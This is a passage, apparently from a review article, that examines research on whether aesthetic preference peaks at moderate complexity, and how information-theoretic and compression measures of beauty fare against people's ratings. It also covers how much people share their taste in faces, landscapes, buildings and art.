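Experiments published since 2024 have both supported and challenged Berlyne's curve. In *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia* (2024), a curve described how listeners' pleasure in rhythmic music varied with complexity better than a straight line did. Pleasure peaked at a higher complexity for people who were more sensitive to musical reward, which is consistent with a peak that differs between people, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2.

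Senn, Hoesl and colleagues (2024), in *Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove*, found that complexity had no significant effect on the urge to move among 179 participants. Several earlier experiments had reported that rhythms of medium complexity give listeners the strongest urge to move. Those experiments measured complexity by syncopation, in which a note comes earlier than the strong beat where the listener expects it. Senn and colleagues instead used 40 drum patterns from commercial recordings, whose complexity other listeners had judged by comparing two patterns at a time.

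Pleasure hardly changed either. In the published ratings, on a seven-point scale, the 13 simplest patterns average 3.59, the middle 14 average 3.63 and the 13 most complex average 3.74. Senn and colleagues suggest that people like simple patterns for their clear beat and complex ones because they are interesting, and that the two effects cancel out. A defender of Berlyne could reply that professional drummers had chosen to play all 40 patterns, so the set may lack the dull and chaotic extremes at which liking would drop.

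The newest study, *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape* (Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 people and 12 budgerigars, which are small parrots, with 20-second sequences made from ten short tones. Some sequences repeated a single pattern throughout, some changed to a new pattern after every four repetitions, and some were random. The people moved freely among three mats, two of which triggered different types of sequence while the third stayed silent. The budgerigars had the same choice among perches.

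| Average time per visit | Repetitive | Changing | Random | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgerigars | 94 s | 109 s | 79 s | 129 s |
| People | 5.5 s | 6.3 s | 6.1 s | 5.9 s |

Among the sounds, both species stayed longest with the changing patterns, which had medium complexity. But people stayed only 0.16 seconds longer with them than with the random ones, and the budgerigars preferred silence to all three sounds. Time spent on a mat is also an indirect measure of liking.

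### The evidence from pictures and objects

Results for things people look at vary more. Van Geert and Wagemans cite studies that found an inverted U for random shapes and drawings of house façades, and others a rising line for textures. In *Influence of Complexity and Gestalt Principles on Aesthetic Preferences for Building Façades* (2024), people rated the simplest façades highest.

Two American experiments found a U-shaped curve, the reverse of Berlyne's. Phillips, Norman and Beers (2010), in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, generated solid objects on a computer by deforming a sphere between 2 and 31 times, which gave ten levels from nearly round to very lumpy. Each of 200 people saw one object from every level and picked the most attractive. Most choices went to the two most complex objects, followed by the simplest. Adkins repeated the test with 204 people. The most complex object was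 again the most popular, with 69 people choosing it as the most beautiful, and the simplest again came next.

Phillips and colleagues considered the objection that their objects were not complex enough to reach the falling side of the curve. They replied that people saw the whole range at once and could judge each object against it, and that few natural objects are more complex than their lumpiest one.

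This upright U contradicts the claim that most people's liking peaks at moderate complexity, but it does not refute Berlyne. Each person chose only one object, so the counts show where different people's favorites lie, not how one person's liking changes with complexity. If some people's liking peaks at the simple end and other people's at the complex end, the counts will form an upright U even though nobody's own ratings do.

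The people in Adkins's experiment (also published as an article, Adkins and Norman 2016) chose among silhouettes of real snowflakes too. The silhouettes had ten levels of complexity, measured by the length of the outline relative to the area. Almost nobody chose from the three simplest levels, and the number of people choosing each level rose with complexity, up to 61 for the most complex. Twelve people chose the most complex snowflake but the simplest solid object, so the level of complexity a person prefers can depend on what they are judging.

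Symmetry is a likely reason for the difference. Snowflakes stay highly symmetrical however intricate they become, but Phillips and colleagues' solid objects lose symmetry as they gain lumps, so the more complex ones are also more disordered.

### Three kinds of complexity

Nadal and colleagues proposed that much of the disagreement has this cause. They had 94 students without art training rate the beauty of 120 images, and then rate 60 of these on seven properties, including the number of elements, the variety of colors and the degree of disorganization. A factor analysis, which groups properties whose ratings rise and fall together, found three kinds of complexity:

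- The amount and variety of elements. Beauty ratings rose with it.
- Disorganization, or how hard it is to make the elements into a coherent scene. The best-organized images got the highest beauty ratings.
- Asymmetry. Beauty ratings seemed to be highest at a moderate level, but this curve was not statistically significant.

Nadal and colleagues then reviewed 15 earlier results. Five of the six from studies that varied the amount or variety of elements showed a rising line. Four of the five from studies of organization showed a falling line or an upright U, and three of the four that involved asymmetry showed an inverted U. These patterns match the team's own findings well, but the team sorted the earlier results after seeing its own, and its images were not designed to vary one kind of complexity at a time.

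Van Geert and Wagemans classify disorganization and asymmetry as a lack of order. By that definition, many experiments that seemed to disagree about complexity had actually varied order. They also cite a 1968 study by E. E. Rump in which people who liked one kind of complexity were no more likely than others to like another kind. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single preferred level of complexity, even for one person.

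### Beautiful, pleasant or likable

Psychologists have tested Berlyne's theory with ratings of beauty, pleasantness or liking, often without explaining their choice. To test whether the choice matters, Marin and colleagues had 206 women rate photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of those photographs, or paintings. Each woman rated one type of picture on one scale. For the photographs and cartoons, complexity had no reliable relation to any of the ratings after the researchers controlled for familiarity. For the paintings, the correlation between complexity and ratings was 0.26 for beauty, −0.16 for pleasantness and 0.02 for liking. Only the correlation with beauty differed reliably from zero.

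The contrast was sharper for music. In a second experiment, 77 women without musical training rated 92 excerpts of 15 seconds each. As complexity increased, beauty ratings followed an inverted U, while pleasantness fell (−0.26) and liking rose (0.29). A researcher using the same music could have found Berlyne's curve, a falling line or a rising line, depending on which rating they asked for. All these effects are small, however.

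### What the picture shows

Complexity may also matter less than meaning. In Nadal and colleagues' experiment, overall complexity affected beauty ratings for only one of four kinds of image, pictures other than museum art that showed recognizable things. In that group, the complex pictures averaged 3.55 out of 5 and the simple ones 2.11. But most of the complex pictures were landscapes and seascapes, while the simple ones showed single objects such as a pencil or some bananas, so the students may have been responding to the subject rather than the complexity.

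In 1990 the psychologist Colin Martindale and colleagues reported experiments in which an object's meaningfulness predicted preference better than its complexity did. Using abstract material reduces the influence of meaning, and the inverted U that Harry Munsinger and William Kessen reported in 1964 came partly from random shapes. But people find meaning in abstract shapes too. Several of Phillips and colleagues' participants said the lumpy objects reminded them of hearts, faces or rocks.

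Martindale also argued, with Kathleen Moore, that people prefer typical examples of a category. *Aesthetic evaluation and the perceived properties of Chinese characters* contrasts this claim with explanations based on complexity. Adkins cites a study in which people found averaged drawings of birds, fish and cars the most attractive. A preference for the typical could look like a preference for moderate complexity, because very plain chairs and very ornate ones are both unusual.

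### Averages that describe nobody

Most of these studies averaged ratings across people before looking for a curve. If one group likes complex images and an equally large group likes simple ones, the average can take almost any shape, depending on how each group's ratings change between the simplest and most complex images.

| Ratings of simple, medium and complex images | Group A | Group B | Average |
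|---|---|---|---|
| Medium images rated nearly as high as the favorite | 2, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 2 | 4.5, 6, 4.5 |
| Medium images rated halfway | 2, 4.5, 7 | 7, 4.5, 2 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Medium images rated nearly as low as the least liked | 2, 3, 7 | 7, 3, 2 | 4.5, 3, 4.5 |

The average in the top row is an inverted U that neither group shows. In the bottom row, the same two preferences produce an upright U. A designer who relied on the averages in the top row would make images of medium complexity, which everyone rates 6, although each group would rate images made for its own taste 7.

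*Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016) found a case like the top row. Thirty people rated 144 gray patterns, each built from circles, hexagons, squares or triangles of decreasing size, first for liking and then for complexity. Average liking plotted against complexity formed an inverted U. When a computer program sorted people by the similarity of their liking ratings alone, the best division was into two groups. In a group of 20, liking fell as complexity rose (a correlation of −0.79), and in the other 10, liking rose with complexity (0.87). Both groups agreed on which patterns were complex, so the difference between them was one of taste.

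Güçlütürk and colleagues concluded that the inverted U can be an artifact of averaging. Two straight lines, one per group, fitted their ratings much better than a single curve for everyone, though the comparison was somewhat biased toward the two lines because the researchers had formed the groups from the same liking ratings. Two straight lines also cannot fully explain the inverted U, since their average is always another straight line, as in the middle row of the table. At least one group's liking must have followed a curve, as in the top row. The experiment shows that a peak in the average need not be where anyone's own peak lies, but each person could still have a curve like Berlyne's, with a peak near one end of the range.

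Researchers have found similar divisions with fractals, patterns that repeat their structure at smaller and smaller scales. The fractal dimension of a flat image runs from 1 to 2 and increases with the share of fine detail. Several studies reported that people in general prefer a dimension of 1.3 to 1.5. But Van Geert and Wagemans note that the participants in these studies fall into three groups. As the dimension increases, one group's liking follows Berlyne's inverted U, another's rises and the third's falls.

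Those studies mostly used irregular fractals like those in nature, such as coastlines. Bies, Blanc-Goldhammer and colleagues (2016), in *Aesthetic Responses to Exact Fractals Driven by Physical Complexity*, used fractals whose parts repeat exactly. Liking rose with fractal dimension for 76 percent of the 42 students and fell for the other 24 percent. Average liking rose and then leveled off. Exact repetition adds order, so this fits the finding that people accept a great deal of detail if it is orderly.

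Street and colleagues looked for differences in preference between men and women and between continents. They gave participants 57 pairs of irregular fractals, with dimensions from 1.1 to 1.9, and asked which of each pair they preferred. They report 443 participants, although their counts for Europe, North America, Central Asia and Africa add up to 493. The favorite dimension overall was 1.2, just below the supposedly universal range.

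Using a statistical model, Street and colleagues estimated that people in every group they compared had an 82 to 89 percent chance of choosing a pattern from the 1.3 to 1.5 range. The chance of choosing the more complex pattern varied much more, from 3 percent in Central Asia to 22 percent in Europe, and from 5 percent for men to 20 percent for women. They therefore consider the preference for the middle range more universal than any preference about complexity itself.

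The percentages are hard to reconcile with the raw choices. Men chose their favorite dimension, 1.2, an average of 7.3 times, when equal liking for all nine dimensions would give 6.3. People who took the simpler pattern 95 percent of the time should have shown a much stronger preference. The raw choices still differ by sex, with women's spread more evenly and peaking at 1.6. A designer who chose 1.2 because it was the most popular dimension overall would therefore be following the men's taste.

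## Beauty as compression

Counting lines, corners or notes gives a different measure of complexity for each class of object. Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, offered one unit for all of them, the bit. In the 1950s, Max Bense in Stuttgart and Abraham Moles in Strasbourg began to restate order and complexity in terms of information theory, an approach that became known as information aesthetics.

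The computer artist Frieder Nake knew many of the people involved. In *Information Aesthetics* (2012) he compares the measure they wanted to a thermometer, which shows one temperature for a room even if one person finds it warm and another chilly. He explains their distrust of feeling as a reaction to the Nazis, who had used aesthetics to display their power.

### Order and complexity in bits

Shannon's entropy is the average uncertainty about which sign comes next. For signs with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

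*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

bits per sign. Take a picture made of small squares in four colors. If all four are equally common, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions identify the color of a square. If one color fills half the picture, another a quarter and the last two an eighth each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. What the signs mean plays no part, as Hernández-Ramírez (2016) stresses in *Overcoming Information Aesthetics*.

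Rul Gunzenhäuser, who worked with Bense, used entropy to rewrite Birkhoff's ratio. He took *H* as the complexity and redundancy as the order. Redundancy is the share by which entropy falls short of its maximum:

*R* = (*H*max − *H*)/*H*max.

In the second picture *R* is 0.25/2, or 0.125, and the aesthetic measure *R*/*H* is about 0.07. If one color covers 99 percent of the squares and another covers the rest, the measure rises to about 12. The measure grows without limit as the picture approaches a single color.

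Moles expected people to find very predictable works banal and very unpredictable ones chaotic, so he multiplied order by complexity. With Gunzenhäuser's definitions, the product *R* × *H* is zero at both extremes and highest when entropy is half its maximum. Eysenck's product had no such peak, because a polygon can gain symmetry and sides together, whereas order as Gunzenhäuser defined it can grow only if complexity shrinks.

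Both formulas depend only on how often each color occurs. With a palette of four colors, a picture that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, which gives the highest possible product. A chessboard meets this condition, and so does a random arrangement of the same squares.

Nake ran into this problem when he tried to generate art from the theory. In Toronto in 1968, he wrote a program that took all the aesthetic measures he knew as input. For each color, he set permitted ranges for its frequency and for measures such as surprise, and the program looked for the highest value of Gunzenhäuser's ratio. It produced a list of color frequencies that an enormous number of different pictures would satisfy, so Nake needed a second program to arrange the colors on a grid. He turned two of the many printouts into finished works, but the experience ended his belief in numerical aesthetics.

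In ISEA Archives' *Panel Statement*, Nake wrote that information aesthetics had "failed miserably" because it tried to define information without a perceiver. Helmar Frank, another member of the movement, had partly accounted for the perceiver by proposing that viewers group small signs into larger ones until the information fits into their short-term memory. A viewer might see a row of dots as a line, and several lines as a house.

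### The blank image and the noise

Unlike entropy calculated from color frequencies, Kolmogorov complexity depends on how the colors are arranged. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few instructions can draw a chessboard. If someone shuffles its squares at random, the shortest program will usually have to list them almost one by one, although the color frequencies haven't changed.

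No general method can find the shortest program for every object, so researchers estimate its length from the size of a compressed file. This estimate can be far too high. For example, ordinary compression software finds no pattern in the digits of π, yet a short program generates them all.

Rigau, Feixas and Sbert (2007), in *Conceptualizing Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure Using Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity*, combined the two ideas. Complexity is the initial uncertainty about the picture, and order is the amount by which the shortest description reduces it. Vila, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Saccade Amplitude and Pupil Diameter Information Channels*, give the formula as

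*M* = (*N* × *H*max − *K*)/(*N* × *H*max),

where *N* is the number of pixels, *H*max is the maximum entropy per pixel and *K* is the size of the compressed file in bits. A gray image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 possible shades has 10,000 pixels at 8 bits each, or 80,000 bits. If it compresses to 20,000 bits, *M* is 0.75.

A blank image compresses to almost nothing, so its *M* is close to 1. An image of random noise hardly compresses at all, so its *M* is close to 0. Equating beauty with shorter descriptions therefore ranks the blank image highest, and equating it with longer ones ranks the noise highest, but people value neither image. Anyone who trains a generator to shrink or enlarge its files, or who evolves art by a compression measure, faces the same problem.

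The formula has been more useful for describing style. Rigau, Feixas and Sbert (2008), in *Informational Dialogue with Van Gogh's Paintings*, found that such measures matched the periods of Van Gogh's work fairly well. According to Vila and colleagues, compressibility fell steadily from his years in Nuenen and Antwerp to his last months in Auvers. If compressibility were used as a beauty score, the typical early picture would rank above those from Saint-Rémy, where he painted *The Starry Night*.

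A measure that multiplies disorder by order, as Moles's did, gives low scores to both extremes. Vila and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, which Sigaki and colleagues calculated for nearly 140,000 paintings from the patterns in two-by-two blocks of pixels. It is zero for complete regularity and for complete randomness. But a high value only means that a painting is somewhere between the two, and so are a vast number of other possible images, which people may like or dislike.

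### Schmidhuber's two proposals

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first tried to base an art form on short descriptions. In *Low-Complexity Art* (1997), he wrote that a drawing should "look right" and that a typical observer should be able to see that a short algorithm can specify it. One example shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower, all made from arcs of circles that follow a simple repeating pattern.

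The first condition excludes the blank image, which doesn't look like a butterfly. But a person has to judge whether a drawing meets the condition, because Schmidhuber offered no formula for looking right. Shortness only helps to choose among drawings that already depict the subject well.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, kept this idea of beauty but made it depend on the observer. Among patterns an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one they can encode in the fewest bits, given what they already know. Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face compactly, as a few deviations from an average one. Schmidhuber uses this to explain why people find typical faces beautiful, and why many prefer faces similar to their own.

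He then separated beauty from interest. A thing is interesting while the observer is still learning to compress it, and the reward is the number of bits saved. In mathematical terms, interest is the rate at which beauty changes over time. With invented numbers, the idea works like this:

| What the observer looks at | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after looking | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
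| Blank screen | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random noise | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Drawing with an unfamiliar rule | 20,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| The same drawing a week later | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

The blank screen and the noise are both boring, because the observer has nothing left to learn about the screen and no observer could learn anything from the noise. The drawing is rewarding while the observer discovers its rule. Afterward it is still beautiful, because its description is short, but it is no longer interesting.

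Schmidhuber reached this definition by correcting an earlier one. In 1990 he designed artificial agents that earned a reward whenever their predictions were wrong, because he assumed that large errors meant there was something to learn. Such an agent can collect rewards forever by watching noise, which it never learns to predict. So in 1991 he began rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. This is an early example of replacing a proxy because optimizing it would lead to worthless behavior.

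Calculating the compression progress an image offers requires a model of how a particular observer encodes images before and after seeing it, so the image file alone is not enough. Schmidhuber's example is Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which tends to appeal more to people who have learned its principles. The same piece can offer progress to one listener and sound like noise to another. For this reason, Schmidhuber rejected the idea of an objective ideal ratio of order to complexity.

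His evidence was mostly informal. He reported that some people found his geometrically constructed drawing of a woman's face beautiful, and that people who understood how he had made the butterfly tended to appreciate it more. A related measure of surprise had helped predict where people look, which is a test of attention. To test pleasure, he could only propose an experiment in which people would learn to anticipate sequences and report how rewarding this felt. If his theory is right, the reward will be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest and will vanish once the improvement stops.

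### File size and people's ratings

Compressed file size predicts reasonably well how complex an image looks to people. In 2011 Alex Forsythe and colleagues asked 240 people to rate the complexity of 800 artworks, decorative images and photographs. The size of the image as a GIF file correlated with the ratings at 0.74, as Carballal, Fernandez-Lozano and colleagues (2020) recount in *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*. In another study by Marin and Leder, the best compression measure reached only about 0.53. Programs that combine many measures do better, and one explained 71 percent of the variance in the ratings of Forsythe's images.

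Beauty is harder to predict. Forsythe and colleagues also tried fractal dimension and concluded that it could not account for beauty judgments by itself.

In *The Enigma of Complexity*, McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and Lomas (2021) tested ten measures on three collections of computer-generated images. Two collections had aesthetic scores from the artist. The third, renderings of forms for 3D printing, had only scores for geometric complexity.

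| Collection | Score | Best measure | Its correlation | Correlation of lossless compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,774 organic forms | Lomas's ratings | JPEG error times relative file size | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 53 line drawings | Artist's ratings | Number of contours | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 2,500 printable forms | Geometric complexity | Detail left after smoothing | 0.77 | 0.76 |

No measure was best for all three. The correlation of 0.87 for Lomas's forms is very high, but it reflects only one man's taste in images from his own system. He also gave a zero to runs that produced no form, and the calculation included every image in the collection. Giving the lowest score to empty or nearly empty images would raise the correlation of almost any complexity measure with his scores.

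In *Complexity and aesthetics in generative and evolutionary art*, McCormack and Cruz Gambardella (2022) ran an online survey to learn what other people liked. They showed 201 people pairs of images from the same collection and asked either which they liked more or which was more complex. They then used the 5,341 answers to rank the images, with a system designed for chess players.

Lomas's ratings had almost no correlation with how much the public liked his forms (0.03). The best measure reached 0.09 for his forms and 0.23 for the printable forms. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella concluded that neither the measures nor the artist can predict what an audience will like.

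The rankings for these two large collections are less reliable than that conclusion suggests. The researchers kept only images whose ranking was sufficiently certain, which left 14 percent of Lomas's forms and 6 percent of the printable ones. This filter was still lenient, because under the chess formulas an image can pass after one or two comparisons, and rankings based on so few choices contain a great deal of chance. Chance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the best measures still correlated with perceived complexity at 0.41 and 0.36 in the same survey. The measures captured complexity better than they captured the public's preferences.

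For the small set of 52 line drawings, the survey did find that the public preferred drawings with lower entropy. The correlation was −0.47, and chance would rarely produce one that strong with this many drawings. Entropy and compressed size were almost interchangeable in this collection, so people tended to like the drawings that compress better. The artist's own ratings leaned slightly toward drawings that compress less well.

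Paintings give similarly inconsistent results. In *Subjective Ratings of Beauty and Aesthetics* (2017), Hayn-Leichsenring, Lehmann and Redies asked people to rate Western oil paintings for beauty, defined as personal liking, and for artistic value. The two ratings correlated with different combinations of image statistics, such as simple properties of color and edges. *Aesthetic Image Statistics Vary with Artistic Genre* (2020), a study of 476 artworks, reports that the relevant statistics also differ between genres.

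The broadest comparison is *Predicting Beauty, Liking, and Aesthetic Quality* (2023), by Ralf Bartho, Katja Thoemmes and Christoph Redies. They tried to predict the ratings in twelve image databases, first from 20 statistical properties of the images and then from the internal activity of a neural network built to recognize objects. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the accuracy of both varied greatly between databases. Ratings of photographs and ratings of paintings also depended on different properties.

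### Ease of perception

A similar theory to Schmidhuber's account of beauty comes from psychology, but it doesn't involve calculating bits. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued that people like what they can easily perceive and understand. This ease, which they called fluency, can come from symmetry, strong contrast between a figure and its background, resemblance to a typical example, or having seen the thing before. Most of these also make an object easier to compress for someone who knows the category, but contrast can speed up perception without shortening the description.

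The blank image is an obvious objection to this theory too, because no image is easier to perceive. Reber and colleagues replied that ease pleases people most when it surprises them and they don't notice where it comes from. The source is obvious in a very simple pattern, so the ease gives little pleasure, but a complex picture that turns out to be easy to grasp can give much more. This reply brings fluency closer to compression progress, since in both accounts pleasure comes from finding more order than expected.

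*Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* (2023) tests fluency with a computer model. It treats a network's activity as efficient if only a few of its units respond strongly to an image, and finds that this property predicts ratings in four collections of faces and paintings. Only two of the collections were rated for beauty itself. A third was rated for how attractive the faces are, and the fourth for whether abstract paintings evoke positive or negative emotion. Efficient activity in a network is also an indirect measure of how easily a person perceives the same image.

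If the visual system has adapted to natural scenes, paintings with similar statistics should be easier to process and therefore more beautiful. *The perceived beauty of art is not strongly calibrated to the statistical…* (2024) tested this on 785 paintings, each rated by about 20 people, and found at most a weak relation.

### Seeing the same paintings again

Repetition allows a more direct experiment because it makes a picture easier to process without changing it. People like the picture more as a result, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

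James Cutting studied how familiarity affects liking for Impressionist paintings in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003). He counted how often books in his university's library reproduced each painting, then showed people pairs of similar works by the same artist. People tended to prefer the painting that appeared in more books. This could mean that familiarity creates liking, or that publishers choose better paintings. To test this, Cutting repeatedly showed the less common paintings during a lecture course, without comment. Afterward the students no longer preferred the more common ones, which suggests that familiarity creates liking.

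Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran suspected that Cutting's result depended on the paintings being good. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), they repeated the procedure with works by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics widely regard as bad. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for the comparison paintings, by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais, did not decline with exposure.

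If ease of processing were all that mattered, repetition should have helped Kinkade as much as Caillebotte. Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing lets people notice quality, or the lack of it. Compression progress allows another explanation, which is that viewers find all the regularities in an obvious picture at the first viewing but can still find new ones in a richer picture at the fifth. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it measured neither what the students noticed nor what they learned. It also used only one bad painter, so the decline may be due to something peculiar to Kinkade's style.

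### Value that depends on learning

Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan combined fluency and learning in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value* (2022). They start from a viewer whose senses have some set of expectations about the world. The value of an object is then a weighted sum,

*A* = *w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × Δ*V*.

The first term, *r*, is the immediate reward, which is higher when the object fits the viewer's current expectations and is therefore easy to process. The second, Δ*V*, is the change in how well prepared the viewer is for what they are likely to see in the future. The weights set how much each term matters to a particular person.

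This second term differs from Schmidhuber's reward, which counts the bits saved on what the observer has already seen. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, learning has value only if it helps with future objects, and it can do harm. For example, someone who mostly meets dogs may become slightly worse at perceiving ordinary dogs after adjusting their expectations to a very strange animal, which makes Δ*V* negative. Noise scores badly on both terms because it is hard to process and teaches nothing useful. A blank wall is easy to process but teaches nothing, so it is rewarded only on the first term.

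In the model, each viewing makes an object more familiar, which raises *r*, but leaves less to learn, which lowers Δ*V*. Repetition can therefore make liking rise, fall, or rise and then fall, depending on the weights and on how much there was to learn at first. This flexibility creates a difficulty similar to the one with Berlyne's movable peak. To test the model, researchers have to estimate a person's weights and expectations, then check whether the model tracks that person's ratings from one image to the next.

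Brielmann, Max Berentelg and Dayan did this in *Modelling Individual Aesthetic Judgements over Time* (2024). They had 59 people rate 55 computer-generated pictures, each a blend of photographs of different dogs. They defined the model's expectations in terms of features from an object-recognition network. The median correlation between the model and a person's own ratings was 0.65, while the group's average ratings barely predicted individual ratings.

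The model also explained more of the variance when it processed the pictures in the order the person had seen them than in a random order. A fixed score for each picture could not produce that difference. This suggests that how much people liked a dog depended partly on the dogs they had just seen, so the best picture to show someone next may change with every picture they see.

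## How much people agree on what is beautiful

In the dog experiment, the group's average ratings barely predicted how much any one person liked a picture. A result like that can mean that people's tastes differ, or that they rate pictures so inconsistently that even their own first ratings would not predict their second. Inconsistent ratings make a good score look worse than it is, while differences in taste limit how accurate a score can be if it gives each image the same number for everyone.

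### Rating everything twice

Shared taste is the part of people's liking that they agree on, and private taste is the stable part that differs from person to person. To separate both from noise, researchers ask many people to rate the same objects twice. If three pictures have average ratings of 2, 4 and 6, a viewer who gives them 5, 4 and 6 both times has a private liking for the first picture. If the viewer gives that picture a 5 one week and a 2 the next, the high rating was probably noise. A viewer who always gives 1, 3 and 5 ranks the pictures in the same order as the averages but rates each one a point lower.

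Each rating is then a sum:

rating = overall average + object's shared appeal + rater's generosity + rater's private liking for the object + noise.

If shared taste, private taste and noise vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. The differences between people's first and second ratings of the same object measure the noise. The spread of the objects' average ratings measures shared taste, and individual departures from those averages that recur in the second ratings measure private taste. The method would fail if people remembered their first answers and repeated them, but *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimates that memory contributes little to repeated beauty ratings.

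Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, applied this method to faces. He asked 31 people to rate the attractiveness of 77 faces on a seven-point scale, and to do it again a week later. Shared taste accounted for 34 percent of the variance, private taste for 33 percent, generosity for 13 percent and noise for 18 percent. The share of stable liking that people had in common was therefore

*s* = 34/(34 + 33) ≈ 0.51.

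In a second experiment, with faces and raters of several races, *s* was 0.44. In a third, with 100 students, it was 0.56.

These figures ignore how generous each rater is, because someone who rates every face a point lower still ranks them in the same order. But Hönekopp found that people who gave lower ratings tended to spend less time looking at the faces, so some of them may really have liked the faces less. If differences in generosity count as private taste, *s* falls to between 0.35 and 0.43.

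Two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.40 in the first experiment, but even one person's ratings a week apart correlated at only 0.74, and people can't be expected to agree with others more than with themselves. By contrast, when people rated faces on gender in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, they agreed with each other (0.79) almost as well as with themselves (0.87), so private standards had little effect on those ratings.

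### Faces, landscapes, buildings and art

A simpler agreement score, "mean-minus-one," needs only one rating of each object per person. Researchers correlate each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else, then average the correlations. They average on a transformed scale because a plain average of correlations is slightly biased. The result measures how well the group's average ratings predict those of a typical member.

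Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, used this score to compare several kinds of image. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the values from the published data:

| Kind of image | Mean-minus-one agreement | Variance explained |
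|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 72% |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 36% |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 | 16% |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 | 14% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 10% |

Vessel and colleagues also measured how hard people would work to keep looking at an image, by letting them press keys rapidly to keep it on the screen. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, reports that agreement was again highest for faces, followed by landscapes, and low for architecture and art.

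Mean-minus-one does not separate private taste from noise, so a low value could reflect careless answers. But carelessness does not seem to explain the low agreement about art. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks twice, a week apart. The women's first and second ratings correlated at 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for artworks, so they were almost as consistent about art as about faces. Ratings by two different women correlated at 0.48 to 0.58 for faces but only about 0.20 for artworks.

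Vessel and colleagues' value for faces is unusually high. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analyzed 2,501 people's ratings of 102 faces and found that the average rating correlated with one person's ratings at only 0.59. One possible reason for the difference is the choice of faces, since people agree more about a set that includes both very attractive and very unattractive ones.

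Hönekopp demonstrated this by splitting each of his sets in two. For the middle half of the faces by average rating, *s* dropped to 0.16, and for the highest and lowest quarters together, it rose to 0.65. The variance due to private taste was almost the same in both halves, but the variance due to shared taste was about ten times as large among the extreme faces. The share *s* depends on the objects being rated as well as the people rating them. *Aesthetics Without Semantics (2025)* reports that most image collections used in aesthetics research lean heavily toward beautiful images, which narrows the range of ratings. Such collections may make people's tastes look more different than a wider range of images would.

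People consistently agree little about abstract images. When Leder and colleagues applied Hönekopp's method to the women who rated by their own taste, *s* was 0.64 for the faces and 0.26 for the artworks. The researchers chose the artworks to differ in how much people liked them, so an ordinary selection of abstract art might give an even lower value.

Bignardi, Smit and colleagues found the same low agreement in a much larger sample of Australian twins (*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains*, 2024). Stable differences between people, including how generously they rated overall, accounted for 69 percent of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44 percent for faces and 35 percent for scenes. People agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of what Vessel and colleagues found.

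Averaged over the three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people. Genes therefore seem to have only a small effect on which images people prefer.

The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics suggests that people agree about faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in everyday life, which leads people to value similar features. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* attributes another explanation to earlier work by Vessel and Nava Rubin, namely that people share the meanings of real-world scenes but each find their own in abstract images. Shared meaning alone does not easily explain the low agreement about buildings, which are as recognizable as landscapes.

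Bruder and colleagues tested whether the contrast between natural and cultural objects extends to voices. They expected 62 listeners to agree most about lullabies, less about pop singing and least about opera, the most specialized style. Agreement was higher for lullabies (0.51) than for pop (0.40), but about as high for opera (0.49). The contrast may not hold outside pictures, or lullabies and opera may differ less in how natural or cultural they are than the researchers assumed.

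### The square-root limit

The share *s* sets a limit on any universal score, meaning one that gives an image the same value for every viewer. Write a person's stable liking for an object as *L* = *T* + *P*, where *T* is shared taste and *P* is private taste, and assume that the two are uncorrelated. Choose units in which the variance of *L* is 1, so that the variance of *T* is *s*. Now suppose that a score measures *T* perfectly. Its covariance with *L* is the variance of *T*, because *P* contributes nothing. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

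*r* = *s*/(√*s* × 1) = √*s*.

If half of a person's stable liking is shared, even a perfect score of shared taste correlates with that person's liking at only 0.71. If a tenth is shared, the limit is 0.32. Applied to the results of Hönekopp and of Leder and colleagues, the formula gives these limits:

| Set of objects | Shared part of stable liking, *s* | Limit, √*s* |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of middling attractiveness | 0.16 | 0.40 |
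| Abstract artworks | 0.26 | 0.51 |
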